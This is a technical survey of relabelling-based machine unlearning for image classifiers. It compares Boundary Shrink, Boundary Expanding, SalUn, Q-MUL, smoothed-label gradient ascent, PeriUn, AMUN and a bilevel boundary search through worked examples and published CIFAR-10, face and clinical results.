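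The training loss also has no term that keeps the forgotten image near the boundary. Chen and colleagues expect Boundary Shrink to leave the forgotten images near the new boundary, with low-confidence predictions, but cross-entropy with a single fixed label is lowest when the network is certain of that label. In the example, the probability of B is 0.52 after one step, which is close to the boundary, but 0.92 after ten. Real images would drift away from the boundary in the same way unless training stopped early. Chen and colleagues fine-tune for ten epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a ten-thousandth of the rate they used for the original CIFAR-10 training. This short, slow training may do as much as the choice of labels to keep images near the boundary.

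"Boundary Unlearning" argues that random labels weaken privacy because excessive uncertainty makes forgotten images conspicuous, yet it also counts low certainty as an advantage of Boundary Shrink. The two claims are compatible if the amount of uncertainty matters. An image on the border between two classes has about half its probability on each, while random labels in a ten-class problem push the probability toward one ninth on every wrong class. A network that had never seen the image would seldom spread its probability so evenly.

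### When the step is too short

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the moved point in the example is still in class A. Boundary Shrink then records A as the "nearest wrong class" and trains the network on the label it should forget. One training step of the same size as before raises the probability of A from 0.68 to 0.76. The published equations allow this because they use whatever class the network predicts for the moved image.

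The value of $\varepsilon$ needed to change the label depends on the image. Here the gap between A and B is 0.8 and falls by 4 for each unit of $\varepsilon$, so the label changes at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Images deep inside their class have a wider gap and usually need a larger step, so a fixed $\varepsilon$ would tend to leave their labels unchanged. In a large forget set, some images would therefore keep their old labels. Because images of one class share features, training on those labels would work against forgetting the rest.

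A very large straight step may pass through the nearest class and end in another, because the gradient describes the network only near the starting image. The label would still be wrong, but it would not be that of the nearest class. Nahass and colleagues also warn that a single step often stalls because the loss varies so irregularly with the pixels.

An engineer can detect steps that were too short by counting the forget-set images that kept their original label. A simple remedy is to assign each of those images the class that had the second-highest logit before the image was moved, which in the example is also B. *AMUN* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) uses a more thorough search for a related method. It starts with a small $\varepsilon$, runs a 50-step attack within that distance, and doubles $\varepsilon$ and repeats the attack until the label changes. In the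 example, with single steps and a starting value of 0.03, this search would fail at 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12 and succeed at 0.24.

Nahass and colleagues build a similar guarantee into their two-level reformulation of Boundary Shrink by requiring the true class's probability to fall below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. Because probabilities add up to one, some other class must then have more than $1/K$, so the predicted label must be wrong. The condition is stricter than necessary. In the example, it requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.37, although the label already changes at 0.2.

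Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measured 100% forget accuracy for Boundary Shrink when they trained it only on a forget set of random CIFAR-10 images. Short steps could explain this if they kept most of the old labels in place, but random labels, which don't depend on any search, also scored 100% in that experiment. A more likely cause is the team's tuning, which favoured settings that made the model resemble a retrained network and may have picked learning rates too low to change much.

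### Why the unmoved image matters

Boundary Shrink uses the moved image only to find a label, then trains the network on the original image with that label. In *AMUN*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues question this choice because the label fits the moved image but contradicts what the network has learned about the original. In the example, label B has a loss of 0.53 at the moved point $(0.7, 0.9)$ but 1.19 at the original point $(1, 0.6)$.

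They tested the difference by fine-tuning ResNet-18 for 20 epochs, using a random tenth of CIFAR-10 as the forget set. Accuracy on the ordinary test set stayed fairly high when they paired the new labels with the moved images, even with no correctly labelled images in the training data. It fell sharply when they paired the same labels with the unmoved images, as Boundary Shrink does, even if the network also trained on the retain set.

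This is good evidence against using Boundary Shrink on scattered examples, but weaker evidence against its original use. Scattered examples belong to classes the network must still recognise, whereas class forgetting is meant to contradict what the network has learned about the class.

### Boundary Expanding

Boundary Expanding avoids the search for neighbours and gives every forget-set image the same new label:

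1. Add an output to the classifier head for a shadow class, with its own row of weights $w_s$ and offset $b_s$.
2. Label every forget-set image as the shadow class and fine-tune the enlarged network on these images.
3. Delete the added output, so that the network returns to its original size.

Chen and colleagues give two reasons why this should work. First, no forget-set image is given the label of a remaining class, so the remaining classes should change little. Second, fine-tuning should gather the network's response to the forgotten class in the new output, and deleting that output should remove that response. What is left should then disperse among the other classes, so an attacker sees only vague logits. Foster, Fogarty and colleagues (2024) likewise write in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* that the deletion leaves the forgotten examples in high-entropy states,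 meaning the network spreads its probability over many classes.

The deletion itself can't do all of this. The shadow row did not exist when the network learned the forgotten class, so that knowledge must be in the feature extractor and the original rows of the head. Deleting the shadow row leaves all of these untouched. Its effect on the probabilities is simply to rescale them. If $p_s$ is the shadow class's probability just before the deletion, every other class $k$ goes from $p_k$ to

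$$\frac{p_k}{1 - p_s}.$$

Removing the shadow class does not change the ranking of the original classes, so if the true class ranked second behind the shadow class, it returns to first place. Boundary Expanding therefore succeeds only if fine-tuning has already moved the true class below at least one other original class. The training loss does not enforce this, because it is low whenever the shadow class scores far above the others.

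### Could the old class win again?

In a simplified example, a ten-class network classifies one image, and training can adjust the logits directly. The true class's logit starts at 10, and the logits of the shadow class and the nine other classes start at 0. Cross-entropy raises the shadow logit at a rate of $1 - p_s$, where $p_s$ is the shadow class's probability, and lowers every other logit at a rate equal to that class's probability. At first, almost all the probability is on the true class, so its logit falls about as fast as the shadow logit rises.

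If the nine other classes are left out of the calculation, the true and shadow logits always add up to 10. They meet at 5 and continue in opposite directions. When the shadow class leads by 4.6, which makes it a hundred times as probable as the true class, the logits are 7.3 and 2.7. Now delete the shadow class. The true class, at 2.7, faces nine classes at 0, and its probability is

$$\frac{e^{2.7}}{e^{2.7} + 9} \approx 0.62 .$$

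Deleting the shadow class brings back the old label. Including the nine other classes in the fine-tuning makes the result slightly worse. Their logits fall to about −0.05, the true class's logit is 2.9 when the shadow class reaches the same lead, and the true class's probability after the deletion is 0.69. Just before the deletion, the network gave the shadow class a probability of more than 98%, so the forgetting would have seemed almost complete.

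Longer training does not solve the problem in this model. Let $z_t$ be the true class's logit and $z_o$ the logit of any of the nine others. If the training steps are small, the quantity

$$e^{-z_o} - e^{-z_t}$$

keeps its starting value of $1 - e^{-10}$, which is just under 1. It is positive, so $z_t$ always remains above $z_o$. The true class falls faster than the others while it leads, but its advantage in speed disappears as the gap closes, so it never drops below them. When $z_t$ reaches 0, the others are at −0.69, and deleting the shadow class would give the true class a probability of 0.18, against 0.09 for each of the others. Chen and colleagues state the aim of Boundary Expanding as a true-class logit of about zero. In this case the logit is exactly zero and the network still gives the old answer, because softmax depends on the differences between logits.

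The true class would take very long to fall even that far, because by then the shadow class leads by about 16, the other ten classes together have less than a millionth of the probability, and the gradient is almost zero.

Training a real network changes its logits indirectly, through weights that include those of the feature extractor, which all the classes share. For a confidently recognised image, the gradient moves the representation roughly along $w_s - w_t$, towards the shadow class's row and away from the true class's. This also changes the logits of the other original classes, and some may rise enough for the true class to lose its lead, which could not happen in the simple model. This evidently happened to most forget-set images in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Chen and colleagues, where only about 9% kept their old label after the deletion. The calculation demonstrates a risk but does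 not predict the result for any particular network.

The risk should be greatest when an engineer freezes the feature extractor and trains only the head. Images of the forgotten class would keep their similar representations, so their logits would change in much the same way as in the simple model. The true class would then probably have the highest logit again once the added output is deleted. Measuring forget accuracy after the deletion is a sensible check, because a measurement taken before it could look nearly perfect whether or not the model later predicts the true class again.

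In the appendix to CLUE, Boundary Expanding left a substantial forget accuracy of 29.5% for one class and 43.3% for another on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Boundary Shrink, which deletes nothing, left 31.2% and 42.9% on the same classes, so these results give no reason to blame Boundary Expanding's deletion step. CLUE tuned each method on a third class and then reused the settings, which may explain part of the shortfall for both.

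### Requirements and directions compared

Boundary shrinking, boundary expanding and random-label unlearning can all run without the retain set. Foster and colleagues point out that this set may be unavailable because storage was too expensive, access to the data has expired, or nobody planned for unlearning when they built the model. But without retained images, the loss has no term to correct damage to the other classes, so the engineer has to rely on a low learning rate, a short run and a suitable choice of labels.

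Foster and colleagues illustrate the danger with a two-dimensional classifier. They took one example from the middle of a class, gave it a false label and trained on that example alone, which destroyed the classifier. A network retrained without the example was almost identical to the original. They reason that a network can't completely forget a point surrounded by similar points without forgetting nearly the whole class. That may be acceptable when the goal is to forget a class, but it is another reason not to use these methods on scattered examples without retained data.

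All three methods start by lowering the true class's logit by about the same amount. For the confident ten-class network from the discussion of random labels, which gives the true class a probability of 0.99, the first gradient step lowers that logit by about 0.99 times the step size. The methods differ in which logits rise and in where the representation moves.

| | Random labels | Boundary Shrink | Boundary Expanding |
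|---|---|---|---|
| False label | Any wrong class | Nearest wrong class | Shadow class |
| Extra work | None | One input gradient and one prediction per image | One temporary output |
| Logits that rise | All nine wrong classes, by 0.11 each on average | One neighbour, by about 1 | Shadow class, by about 1 |
| Direction of the representation | Towards the average of the other classes | Towards the neighbour | Towards the new row |

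Boundary Shrink behaves most like a retrained network, provided that the original network's nearest wrong class is also the one a retrained network would choose. The plots by Chen and colleagues suggest that the match is incomplete. After Boundary Shrink, the forgotten images got the labels of neighbouring classes, but their cluster spread out less than in the retrained network. After Boundary Expanding, the cluster had moved away from the centre of the plot. This fits a push towards a new row of weights, whose direction has no particular connection to any existing class. Once that row is removed, each image takes whichever label has the highest logit at its new position.

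In principle, Boundary Shrink adds little work, since finding the labels takes one gradient computation and one further prediction for each forget-set image, roughly as much compute as one epoch of fine-tuning. Foster and colleagues write that the method scales poorly with model and input size, but fine-tuning also takes more compute as both grow, so the search should remain a similar share of the total. Chen and colleagues nevertheless needed about six times as long for Boundary Shrink as for Boundary Expanding on CIFAR-10. A single search would not explain that difference, so their code may repeat the search during training. *Layer Attack Unlearning* (2023) describes a search that takes less compute because it starts from the image's representation and computes the gradient through the classifier head alone. If the head is a single linear layer, this matches the worked example, where every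 boundary is a straight line.

In their conference slides, Chen and colleagues suggest that running Boundary Expanding first and Boundary Shrink second may work best. This order makes sense because, if some images return to their old class when the shadow output is deleted, Boundary Shrink can still move them to a neighbouring class, as long as its step is long enough to cross the boundary. In the same slides, they report that Boundary Shrink can make a network forget an entire class using only some of that class's images.

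## Variants that choose the labels, samples or weights more carefully

Plain relabelling gives every forget-set image a wrong label and lets training change every weight in the network. Later methods try to limit the side effects by choosing the weights, labels or images more carefully. Most are evaluated by their average gap, which is the average absolute difference between the unlearned network and the retrained reference across forget accuracy, retain accuracy, test accuracy and a membership-inference score. The membership tests differ between papers, so these gaps are comparable only within one paper.

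### Changing only some of the weights

SalUn, which Fan and colleagues published in 2023, trains on random labels but freezes about half of the network. It picks the half before unlearning starts, by checking how strongly each weight affects the loss on the forget set. If $\theta_o$ stands for the original weights and $\ell_f$ for the cross-entropy loss on the forget set with its true labels, the mask is

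$$m = \mathbb{1}\big(\,|\nabla_\theta\, \ell_f(\theta_o)| \ge \gamma\,\big).$$

The mask is 1 for every weight whose gradient has a size of at least $\gamma$, and 0 for the rest. Fan and colleagues set $\gamma$ at the median. If four weights have gradients of 0.5, −0.02, −0.3 and 0.01, those with 0.5 and −0.3 can change and the others keep their values. The unlearned weights are then

$$\theta_u = \theta_o + m \odot \Delta\theta,$$

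where $\odot$ multiplies weight by weight and training adjusts only $\Delta\theta$. A weight that hardly affects the forget set presumably serves other images, so leaving it alone should protect them.

When the forget set was a random tenth of CIFAR-10, SalUn had an average gap of 1.15, against 7.15 for plain random labels, 2.67 for Boundary Shrink and 2.76 for Boundary Expanding. Nearly all of its lead over random labels came from the membership test. Their forget accuracies were about equally far from the reference's 94.76%, at 92.39% for random labels and 97.15% for SalUn. When the forget set was half of the data, SalUn's gap was 2.65 against 6.65 for plain random labels, but its test accuracy was 89.29%, two points lower. SalUn's mask also did not save time.

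Other teams have had mixed results with SalUn. In a CIFAR-10 comparison by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, its gap was 1.44, only slightly better than the 1.74 for random labels. In *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning*, Di, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured a gap of 28.74 for SalUn and 2.57 for random labels. SalUn's gap was so large mainly because their run misclassified almost half of the forget set. Tuning probably explains much of this spread. However, Habbati and colleagues, who kept the random-label loss fixed and varied only the mask, question whether the method works because of saliency.

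### Labels close to the original

A quantized network stores each weight in a few bits so that it fits on a phone or a sensor. A four-bit weight can take only 16 values. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Machine Unlearning for Quantized Neural Networks via Adaptive Gradient Reweighting*, found that random-label unlearning on CIFAR-10 left an average gap of 1.92 in a quantized ResNet-18 and 1.05 in the full-precision version. They partly blamed labels that have nothing to do with the image, such as "car" for a photograph of a cat.

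Their alternative, "similar labels", assigns the class whose probability is closest to that of the true class $y$:

$$\arg\min_{k\neq y}\,|p_k - p_y|.$$

As long as the network still ranks the true class first, the new label is the class it ranks second. For the earlier photograph, with probabilities of 0.84 for automobile, 0.11 for truck and 0.04 for ship, the new label is truck. Boundary Shrink would usually find the same class, but it needs a gradient with respect to the pixels.

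The two rules start to give different labels once training begins, because Tong and colleagues choose the labels again in every epoch, using the current network. Suppose the network now gives the photograph a probability of 0.10 for automobile, 0.85 for truck and 0.05 for ship. Ship's probability is now the closest to automobile's, so ship becomes the label. The rule stops reinforcing truck once truck's probability is high, which may keep the network from assigning nearly all the probability to one wrong class.

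Tong and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that a similar label and the original label pull the weights in almost the same direction, with a cosine close to 1. This argument fails for a confident network. In the photograph's original state, the cosine between the logit gradients for automobile and truck is −0.95, so the two labels pull in nearly opposite directions. For automobile and ship it is −0.63. The cosines are the same for the weights of the classifier head, because each row changes by its logit's gradient times the same representation. A similar label therefore opposes the old one more directly than a dissimilar label does. That may be the rule's real advantage, because training on "truck" changes the relative scores of automobile and truck while hardly affecting the score for ship.

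The full method, Q-MUL, also balances the two halves of the training loss. Before each epoch it measures the average gradient size on the forget set, $G_f$, and on the retain set, $G_r$, and weights the losses by

$$\alpha_f = \frac{G_r}{G_f+G_r},\qquad \alpha_r = \frac{G_f}{G_f+G_r}.$$

The half with the larger gradients gets the smaller weight, so neither half dominates. Tong and colleagues tested the two components separately on a quantized ResNet-18, with a random tenth of CIFAR-100 as the forget set. The second row below is their ordinary random-label baseline. In the third, they switched similar labels off and presumably went back to random ones.

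| Labels | Balanced losses | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy (training images) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | – | 74.76% | 99.98% | 0 |
| Random | No | 68.51% | 98.91% | 9.89 |
| Random | Yes | 73.67% | 96.46% | 4.10 |
| Similar | No | 69.84% | 92.08% | 4.57 |
| Similar | Yes | 75.71% | 97.89% | 3.11 |

Similar labels narrow the gap by 5.3 points on their own but by only one point when the losses are already balanced. Without balancing, they also leave retain accuracy almost seven points lower than random labels do, although they were introduced to protect the other images. The full Q-MUL method still had a smaller gap than SalUn's 6.05 in this test. On CIFAR-10 the two were almost equal, at 1.30 and 1.31, and when half of CIFAR-100 had to be forgotten, Q-MUL's lead was small, at 7.06 against 7.33. Q-MUL also came closer to the reference than the other methods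 did on a full-precision ResNet-18, so its use isn't limited to quantized networks.

### Smoothed labels and gradient ascent

Di and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference, start from gradient ascent. Its weakness is a slow start, because a network that has memorised an image has almost no gradient there. They fix this with label smoothing, a common training trick that moves some of the target from the true class to all the classes. With $K$ classes, a smoothing rate $\alpha$ and $e_y$ for the vector that is 1 at the true class and 0 elsewhere, the smoothed label is

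$$(1-\alpha)\,e_y + \frac{\alpha}{K}\,(1,\dots,1).$$

Ordinary smoothing uses a small positive rate. Di and colleagues use a negative one, which raises the true class's target above 1 and lowers the others below 0. With ten classes and $\alpha=-0.4$, the true class gets 1.36 and each wrong class gets −0.04. Maximising the cross-entropy on this label is the same as minimising

$$1.36\,\log p_y \;-\; 0.04\sum_{k\neq y}\log p_k .$$

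The method combines gradient ascent with random-label unlearning. The $\log p_y$ term is a slightly strengthened form of gradient ascent. The sum is the random-label loss averaged over all nine wrong classes, with a total weight of 0.36.

The blend fixes the slow start. Its gradient on the true logit has magnitude $1.36 - p_y$, which is 0.37 when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.01 for plain ascent. Like gradient ascent, the blend has no minimum, so the retain loss still has to keep the network from changing too much, and Di and colleagues give that loss more than 90% of the weight.

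UGradSL stops after passing through the forget set, while its slower version, UGradSL+, passes through the whole retain set. When the task was to forget a random tenth of CIFAR-100, UGradSL+ had an average gap of 3.75 in 3.5 minutes, UGradSL 6.95 in about half a minute, and random labels 7.41 in 1.2 minutes. When the task was to forget a whole CIFAR-100 class, the average gap was 0.64 for UGradSL+ and 1.61 for random labels, but 11.93 for UGradSL.

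The ranking of UGradSL and UGradSL+ reversed in a third test. Di and colleagues trained a network to sort images into 20 broad groups, such as fish, and then removed one of the five kinds of image in one group. A retrained network still classified 87% of the removed images correctly, because it had learned the group from the other four kinds. After UGradSL+, the network classified only 22% correctly, and the average gap was 32.20, worse than the 28.67 for random labels. After UGradSL, it classified 77% correctly, with an average gap of 7.03. To choose between the two versions, an engineer would have to know in advance how much of the removed data a retrained network would still classify correctly.

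Di and colleagues also prove a privacy result, in which the ideal network gives every label the same probability on a forgotten image. With ten classes and a rate of −0.4, this happens when ordinary training has 1.4 times the weight of unlearning. This ideal is strange for scattered images, because a retrained network classifies most of them correctly, often with confidence.

An optional version sets the rate for each image separately. The idea is that an image surrounded by similar retained images needs less forgetting and should get a smaller rate, but the printed formula gives it a larger one.

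### Relabelling only the uncertain images

Gentler labels still train the network to misclassify the forget set, whereas a network retrained without that set classifies most of its images correctly when they are scattered across classes. *FaLW* (2026) points out that training on the forget set alone has no proper stopping point and tends to make the network forget too much.

*PeriUn* (Yoo, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies unlearning to only part of the forget set. The paper compared original networks with reference networks retrained without 3,000 random images. The predictions that changed from right to wrong were mostly for images on which the original network had been less confident, meaning that they lay near a decision boundary. Confident predictions mostly stayed the same after retraining. PeriUn therefore ranks the forget-set images by the original network's highest class probability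 and passes only the lowest-ranked share to an unlearning method such as SalUn.

Yoo and colleagues use the same score as Tang and Khanna, a product of three accuracy comparisons in which 100 is a perfect match. PeriUn improved SalUn most on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, with a VGG16 network. The reference classified 59.90% of the forget set correctly, compared with 35.64% for SalUn alone and 62.94% for SalUn with PeriUn. Adding PeriUn raised SalUn's score from 74.01 to 96.05. It also raised the score of plain random labels from 53.51 to 79.99 in the same test, and by even more on CIFAR-100, from 59.33 to 95.65.

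They tried relabelling 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 100% of the forget set. In all four setups, the best of these percentages was the smallest one above the reference model's error rate on those images.

| Dataset and network | Reference's error on the forget set | Best share to relabel | SalUn alone | SalUn with PeriUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 7.45% | 10% | 96.77 | 97.92 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 23.85% | 30% | 94.58 | 97.78 |
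| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 35.79% | 50% | 89.39 | 97.55 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG16 | 40.10% | 50% | 74.01 | 96.05 |

This pattern lets an engineer estimate the right share of images to relabel without retraining anything, because the original network's error on ordinary test images is within about a point of the reference's error in every setup. It also suggests that much of the improvement could come from relabelling the right number of images rather than from choosing them carefully, since the score only counts how many images the network gets wrong. Relabelling a random subset of the same size would be a good way to test this.

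The membership results were more mixed. SalUn with PeriUn came closer to the reference than every other method on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet with VGG16, but a combination of gradient ascent and retain-set training did better in the other two setups. On TinyImageNet with VGG16, the attack classified 61.37% of the forget set as unseen for the reference, 81.73% after SalUn and 49.75% after SalUn with PeriUn. With PeriUn, too many images looked like training data, as one would expect when half of them are left alone. PeriUn also does nothing for a person whose photograph the network recognises with confidence. This is often right, since a typical photograph needs little unlearning, but a network can also be confident about an unusual image because it has memorised it.

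### Training on a copy across the boundary

Boundary Shrink uses the moved image only to choose a wrong label for the original. AMUN, by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, fine-tunes the network on both images, giving the original its correct label and the moved copy the wrong label that the network already assigns it. It also trains on the retain set if that is available. AMUN is meant to make the network less confident about the original image rather than misclassify it, because lower confidence is the main thing that distinguishes a retrained network's predictions on images it never saw.

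A short calculation shows why the copy has this effect. Let $g$ be the true class's logit minus the logit of the copy's wrong class. Suppose $g$ can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the copy $x'$ lies at distance $\delta$ from the original $x$, and the wrong class leads by $m$ at the copy. Then

$$g(x) \le L\delta - m.$$

If $L\delta$ is 3 and $m$ is 1, the true class can lead by at most 2 on the original image, so its probability can't exceed 0.88. Fine-tuning on the copy raises $m$ and lowers this limit, unless the network becomes steeper at the same time. The limit is also lower for closer copies, which is why AMUN uses the closest one it can find.

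Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues prove a related bound for a single gradient step on one image. The squared distance between the unlearned weights and the retrained ones grows by at most

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,(L\delta - C),$$

where $\beta$ limits how sharply the loss curves and $C$ is larger when the copy would also fool the retrained network. The step is certain to help only if $C$ exceeds $L\delta$. The proof assumes a convex loss, which deep networks don't have, so it is better read as advice to use close copies and smooth networks than as a guarantee.

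Their experiments support the choice of copies. Besides the unmoved images with boundary labels, which damaged the network, they tried random points at the same distance with the same wrong label, and the moved images with a different wrong label. Both lowered test accuracy, so the copy's position and its label both matter.

They then compared average gaps for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, over 27 runs of each method.

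| Method | Forget 10%, with retain set | Forget 50%, with retain set | Forget 10%, no retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMUN | 0.62 | 0.33 | 1.94 |
| SalUn | 1.44 | 1.36 | 4.11 |
| Random labels | 1.74 | 1.38 | 4.31 |
| Boundary Shrink | 3.48 | 32.01 | 4.20 |

When AMUN had the retain set and had to forget a tenth of the data, a strong membership attack on it scored 50.18, where 50 is random guessing. Without the retain set, AMUN's forget accuracy of 94.28% almost matched the reference's 94.49%, but its test accuracy was 91.67%, nearly three points too low. Adding SalUn's mask slightly reduced the gap without the retain set, from 1.94 to 1.77, but made no real difference with it.

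AMUN is suited to forgetting scattered images but not whole classes, because training on the correct labels keeps the class in the network. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025), a thesis that also covers AMUN, replaces AMUN's copies with soft labels that favour similar classes when the goal is to forget a class.

### A repeated, noisy search for the boundary

Nahass and colleagues keep Boundary Shrink's relabelling and improve the search that produces the labels. They call their method bilevel because it has an inner problem, finding a small change $\delta$ to the image that takes it across the boundary, and an outer problem, fine-tuning the network on the unmoved image with the label found there. The inner search repeats the step

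$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \frac{c}{t}\,\operatorname{sign}\big(g - \lambda\delta + \gamma z\big)$$

for $t = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. Here $g$ is the gradient of the original network's loss with respect to the pixels, $z$ is random noise and $c$ sets the size of the first step. The noise, scaled by $\gamma$, helps the search escape places where a plain gradient step would stall. The term with $\lambda$ pulls the point back towards the original image, so that the search finds a nearby part of the boundary. (The main text prints a plus sign before $\lambda$, which would push the point away. The derivation in the appendix gives the minus.) Setting $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to zero leaves the plain sign step, and a single such step is Boundary Shrink.

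Nahass and colleagues prove that the search converges. For an image with $D$ pixel values and a loss whose gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$, they state that the expected size of the gradient falls to any chosen threshold $\epsilon$ within a number of steps proportional to $DL/\epsilon$. The theorem holds only with the noise, so it doesn't apply to Boundary Shrink itself. It also doesn't cover the fine-tuning that follows the search.

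The guarantee is limited even for the search, because a small gradient doesn't mean that the point has crossed the boundary. A very confident network has an almost flat loss around its training images, so the original image, with its original label, may already satisfy the condition. The step count also looks optimistic. With steps of $c/t$, a pixel can move by at most about $c\ln T$ in $T$ steps, so reaching a distant boundary could take exponentially many steps.

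In their clinical tests, Nahass and colleagues tried to make a network forget a kind of image rather than particular images. In one test, they trained a network to sort photographs of the retina into three disease groups, then made it unlearn the training images taken with one scanner model. In the other, the network sorted photographs of the eye area into three conditions, and they made it unlearn images of eyes with an opening at least 12 mm high. In both tests, they measured forget accuracy on new images with the same property.

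| | Scanner: other images | Scanner: forget accuracy | Eye opening: other images | Eye opening: forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 71% | 55% | 97% | 100% |
| Boundary Shrink | 49% | 9% | 91% | 50% |
| Bilevel method | 51% | 10% | 91% | 38% |

The bilevel method performs almost the same as Boundary Shrink in the scanner test, and both lower the network's accuracy on retained images by about 20 points. A forget accuracy of 10% is well below the one-third expected from random guessing among three equally common diseases, so the network's outputs must still depend on some information about the correct diagnosis.

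In the eye-opening test, every forget accuracy that Nahass and colleagues report is a multiple of one eighth, which suggests that they tested on as few as eight images. If so, the lead over Boundary Shrink would come from a single image. The reference model, retrained without the forget data, classified all of these images correctly, so removing that data does not explain any errors an unlearned model makes on them.

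Tuning also favours the new method. Nahass and colleagues searched over several values of $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ and reported the best pair. The search included setting both to zero, which gives Boundary Shrink, so the bilevel method could hardly score worse than Boundary Shrink on the measure they used to choose the pair. The bilevel method does save time compared with retraining, taking 134 seconds on CIFAR-10 instead of 1,502.

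The scanner test met the researchers' own goal, which is for the model to give wrong answers on the forget set. They acknowledge that if a hospital patient asks for deletion, the unlearned model could actively misclassify that patient's future scans. They suggest keeping registers of the patients and groups that a model has unlearned, and rules against using such models inappropriately for diagnosis. But keeping a register of people who asked to be forgotten fits awkwardly with a right to erasure, and it is hard to call a model maintained if nobody can safely use it on some patients.

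### Do boundary labels improve on random ones?

Of these variants, similar labels come closest to Boundary Shrink, because they replace the random label with a neighbouring class. PeriUn keeps the labels random but uses them only on images near a boundary. SalUn's mask and the smoothed labels do not depend on neighbours. *Delete and Retain* (2025) also applies the idea to text, describing a method for document classifiers that reassigns a removed class to the highest-scoring remaining one, with random relabelling as the baseline.

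When a whole class is to be forgotten, there is good reason to choose labels from similar classes, because a network retrained without that class assigns its images mainly to a few similar ones. Labels drawn uniformly at random don't reproduce this pattern. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) spreads each forgotten image's target over the remaining classes, giving a larger share to those whose weights in the classifier head resemble the forgotten class's. An attacker could detect the forgotten images more easily when the target favoured similar classes less strongly. Spreading the target also avoids a problem with Boundary Shrink, which pushes each image towards a confident prediction of a single neighbouring class.

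Evidence conflicts on whether similar labels work better than random ones for forgetting scattered images. Similar labels did better in the ablation by Tong and colleagues, by a margin that depended on the loss balancing. But when Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues gave both Boundary Shrink and random labelling the retain set, Boundary Shrink's average gap was twice as large as random labelling's when forgetting a tenth of the data, and more than twenty times as large when forgetting half. The results may differ partly because Boundary Shrink fixes its labels using the original network, whereas the similar labels in Tong and colleagues' method change during training.

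*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) tested soft labels that were not forced to be wrong. Each forget-set image got a label made from the labels of its 500 or 1,000 nearest retained images, which can include the correct class. The network kept its accuracy on the retain and test sets fairly well but did not match a retrained network's behaviour on the forget set. Labels from a small teacher network trained on nearby retained images brought it closer. The teacher had learned from those images how to classify new ones, as a retrained network does, whereas a count of neighbouring labels only records which classes are nearby.

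## Accuracy on forgotten and remaining data

In 2023, Chen and colleagues published the accuracy comparison that first supported boundary labels over random ones. They trained All-CNN, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, then made it forget one class of 5,000 images. Random labels, Boundary Shrink and Boundary Expanding all used only the forget set.

| Method | Forget accuracy (training images) | Retain accuracy (training images) | Retain accuracy (test images) |
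|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 99.92% | 99.97% | 84.83% |
| Retrained reference | 0.00% | 100.00% | 85.74% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.22% | 100.00% | 86.50% |
| Random labels | 10.40% | 98.49% | 81.81% |
| Boundary Shrink | 5.94% | 99.24% | 83.13% |
| Boundary Expanding | 8.96% | 98.03% | 81.07% |

Boundary Shrink did better than random labels and Boundary Expanding in every column. Compared with random labels, it left the model classifying 223 fewer of the 5,000 forgotten images correctly, and its accuracy on retained test images was 1.3 points higher. Boundary Expanding forgot slightly more than random labels did and lost slightly more accuracy on the retained classes. Chen and colleagues give one figure per method and don't report how results vary between runs or between forgotten classes, so differences this small could partly be due to chance.

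They also report a forget accuracy of 5.94% for Boundary Shrink on test images, the same as on training images. The test figure can't be right, because CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test images per class, so accuracy on one class must be a multiple of 0.1%. Most likely someone copied the training figure into the wrong row.

Plain fine-tuning on the retain set beat all three methods on accuracy. Chen and colleagues rejected it because it took much longer and did poorly on their membership test. Khalil and colleagues later saw the same pattern when they removed trucks from CIFAR-10, where fine-tuning almost matched the retrained reference. They connect this with earlier work showing that forgetting is easier when the forget set and the retain set have less in common. When the forget set is a whole class, low forget accuracy is therefore easy to achieve, and the damage to the other classes is a better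 guide to a method's quality.

For face recognition, Chen and colleagues used ten celebrities from VGGFace2 and a larger network, ResNet-50, pretrained on faces. Forget accuracy on training photographs fell to 4.29% with random labels, 1.54% with Boundary Shrink and 4.22% with Boundary Expanding. Retain accuracy on training photographs was similar for all three, at 98.89%, 98.57% and 98.20%. On new photographs of the nine remaining people, accuracy differed more, at 95.14% for random labels, 99.72% for Boundary Shrink and 97.12% for Boundary Expanding.

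Real face systems often search for matching photographs instead of choosing among ten names. *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion* (2025) adapts both kinds of label to this task and measures mean average precision, which is high when a search ranks photographs of the right person first. For the forgotten people, mean average precision was 87.73% after unlearning with random labels and 60.23% after Boundary Shrink. Boundary Shrink also lowered scores on the two benchmarks of retained faces by about 1.5 points more than random labels did. Even after Boundary Shrink, the system could usually identify forgotten people, since the top search result was correct 96.53% of the time.

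### How much faster than retraining?

On CIFAR-10, Boundary Expanding was 29.7 times as fast as retraining and Boundary Shrink was 4.8 times as fast. On faces, they were 26.6 and 11.7 times as fast, respectively. The speed-ups Chen and colleagues advertise, 17 times on CIFAR-10 and 19 times on faces, are averages across the two methods.

Averaging the ratios also overstates the two methods' combined speed-up. Running each method once would give a combined speed-up of 8.3 times over two retrainings on CIFAR-10, and 16.3 times on the face data.

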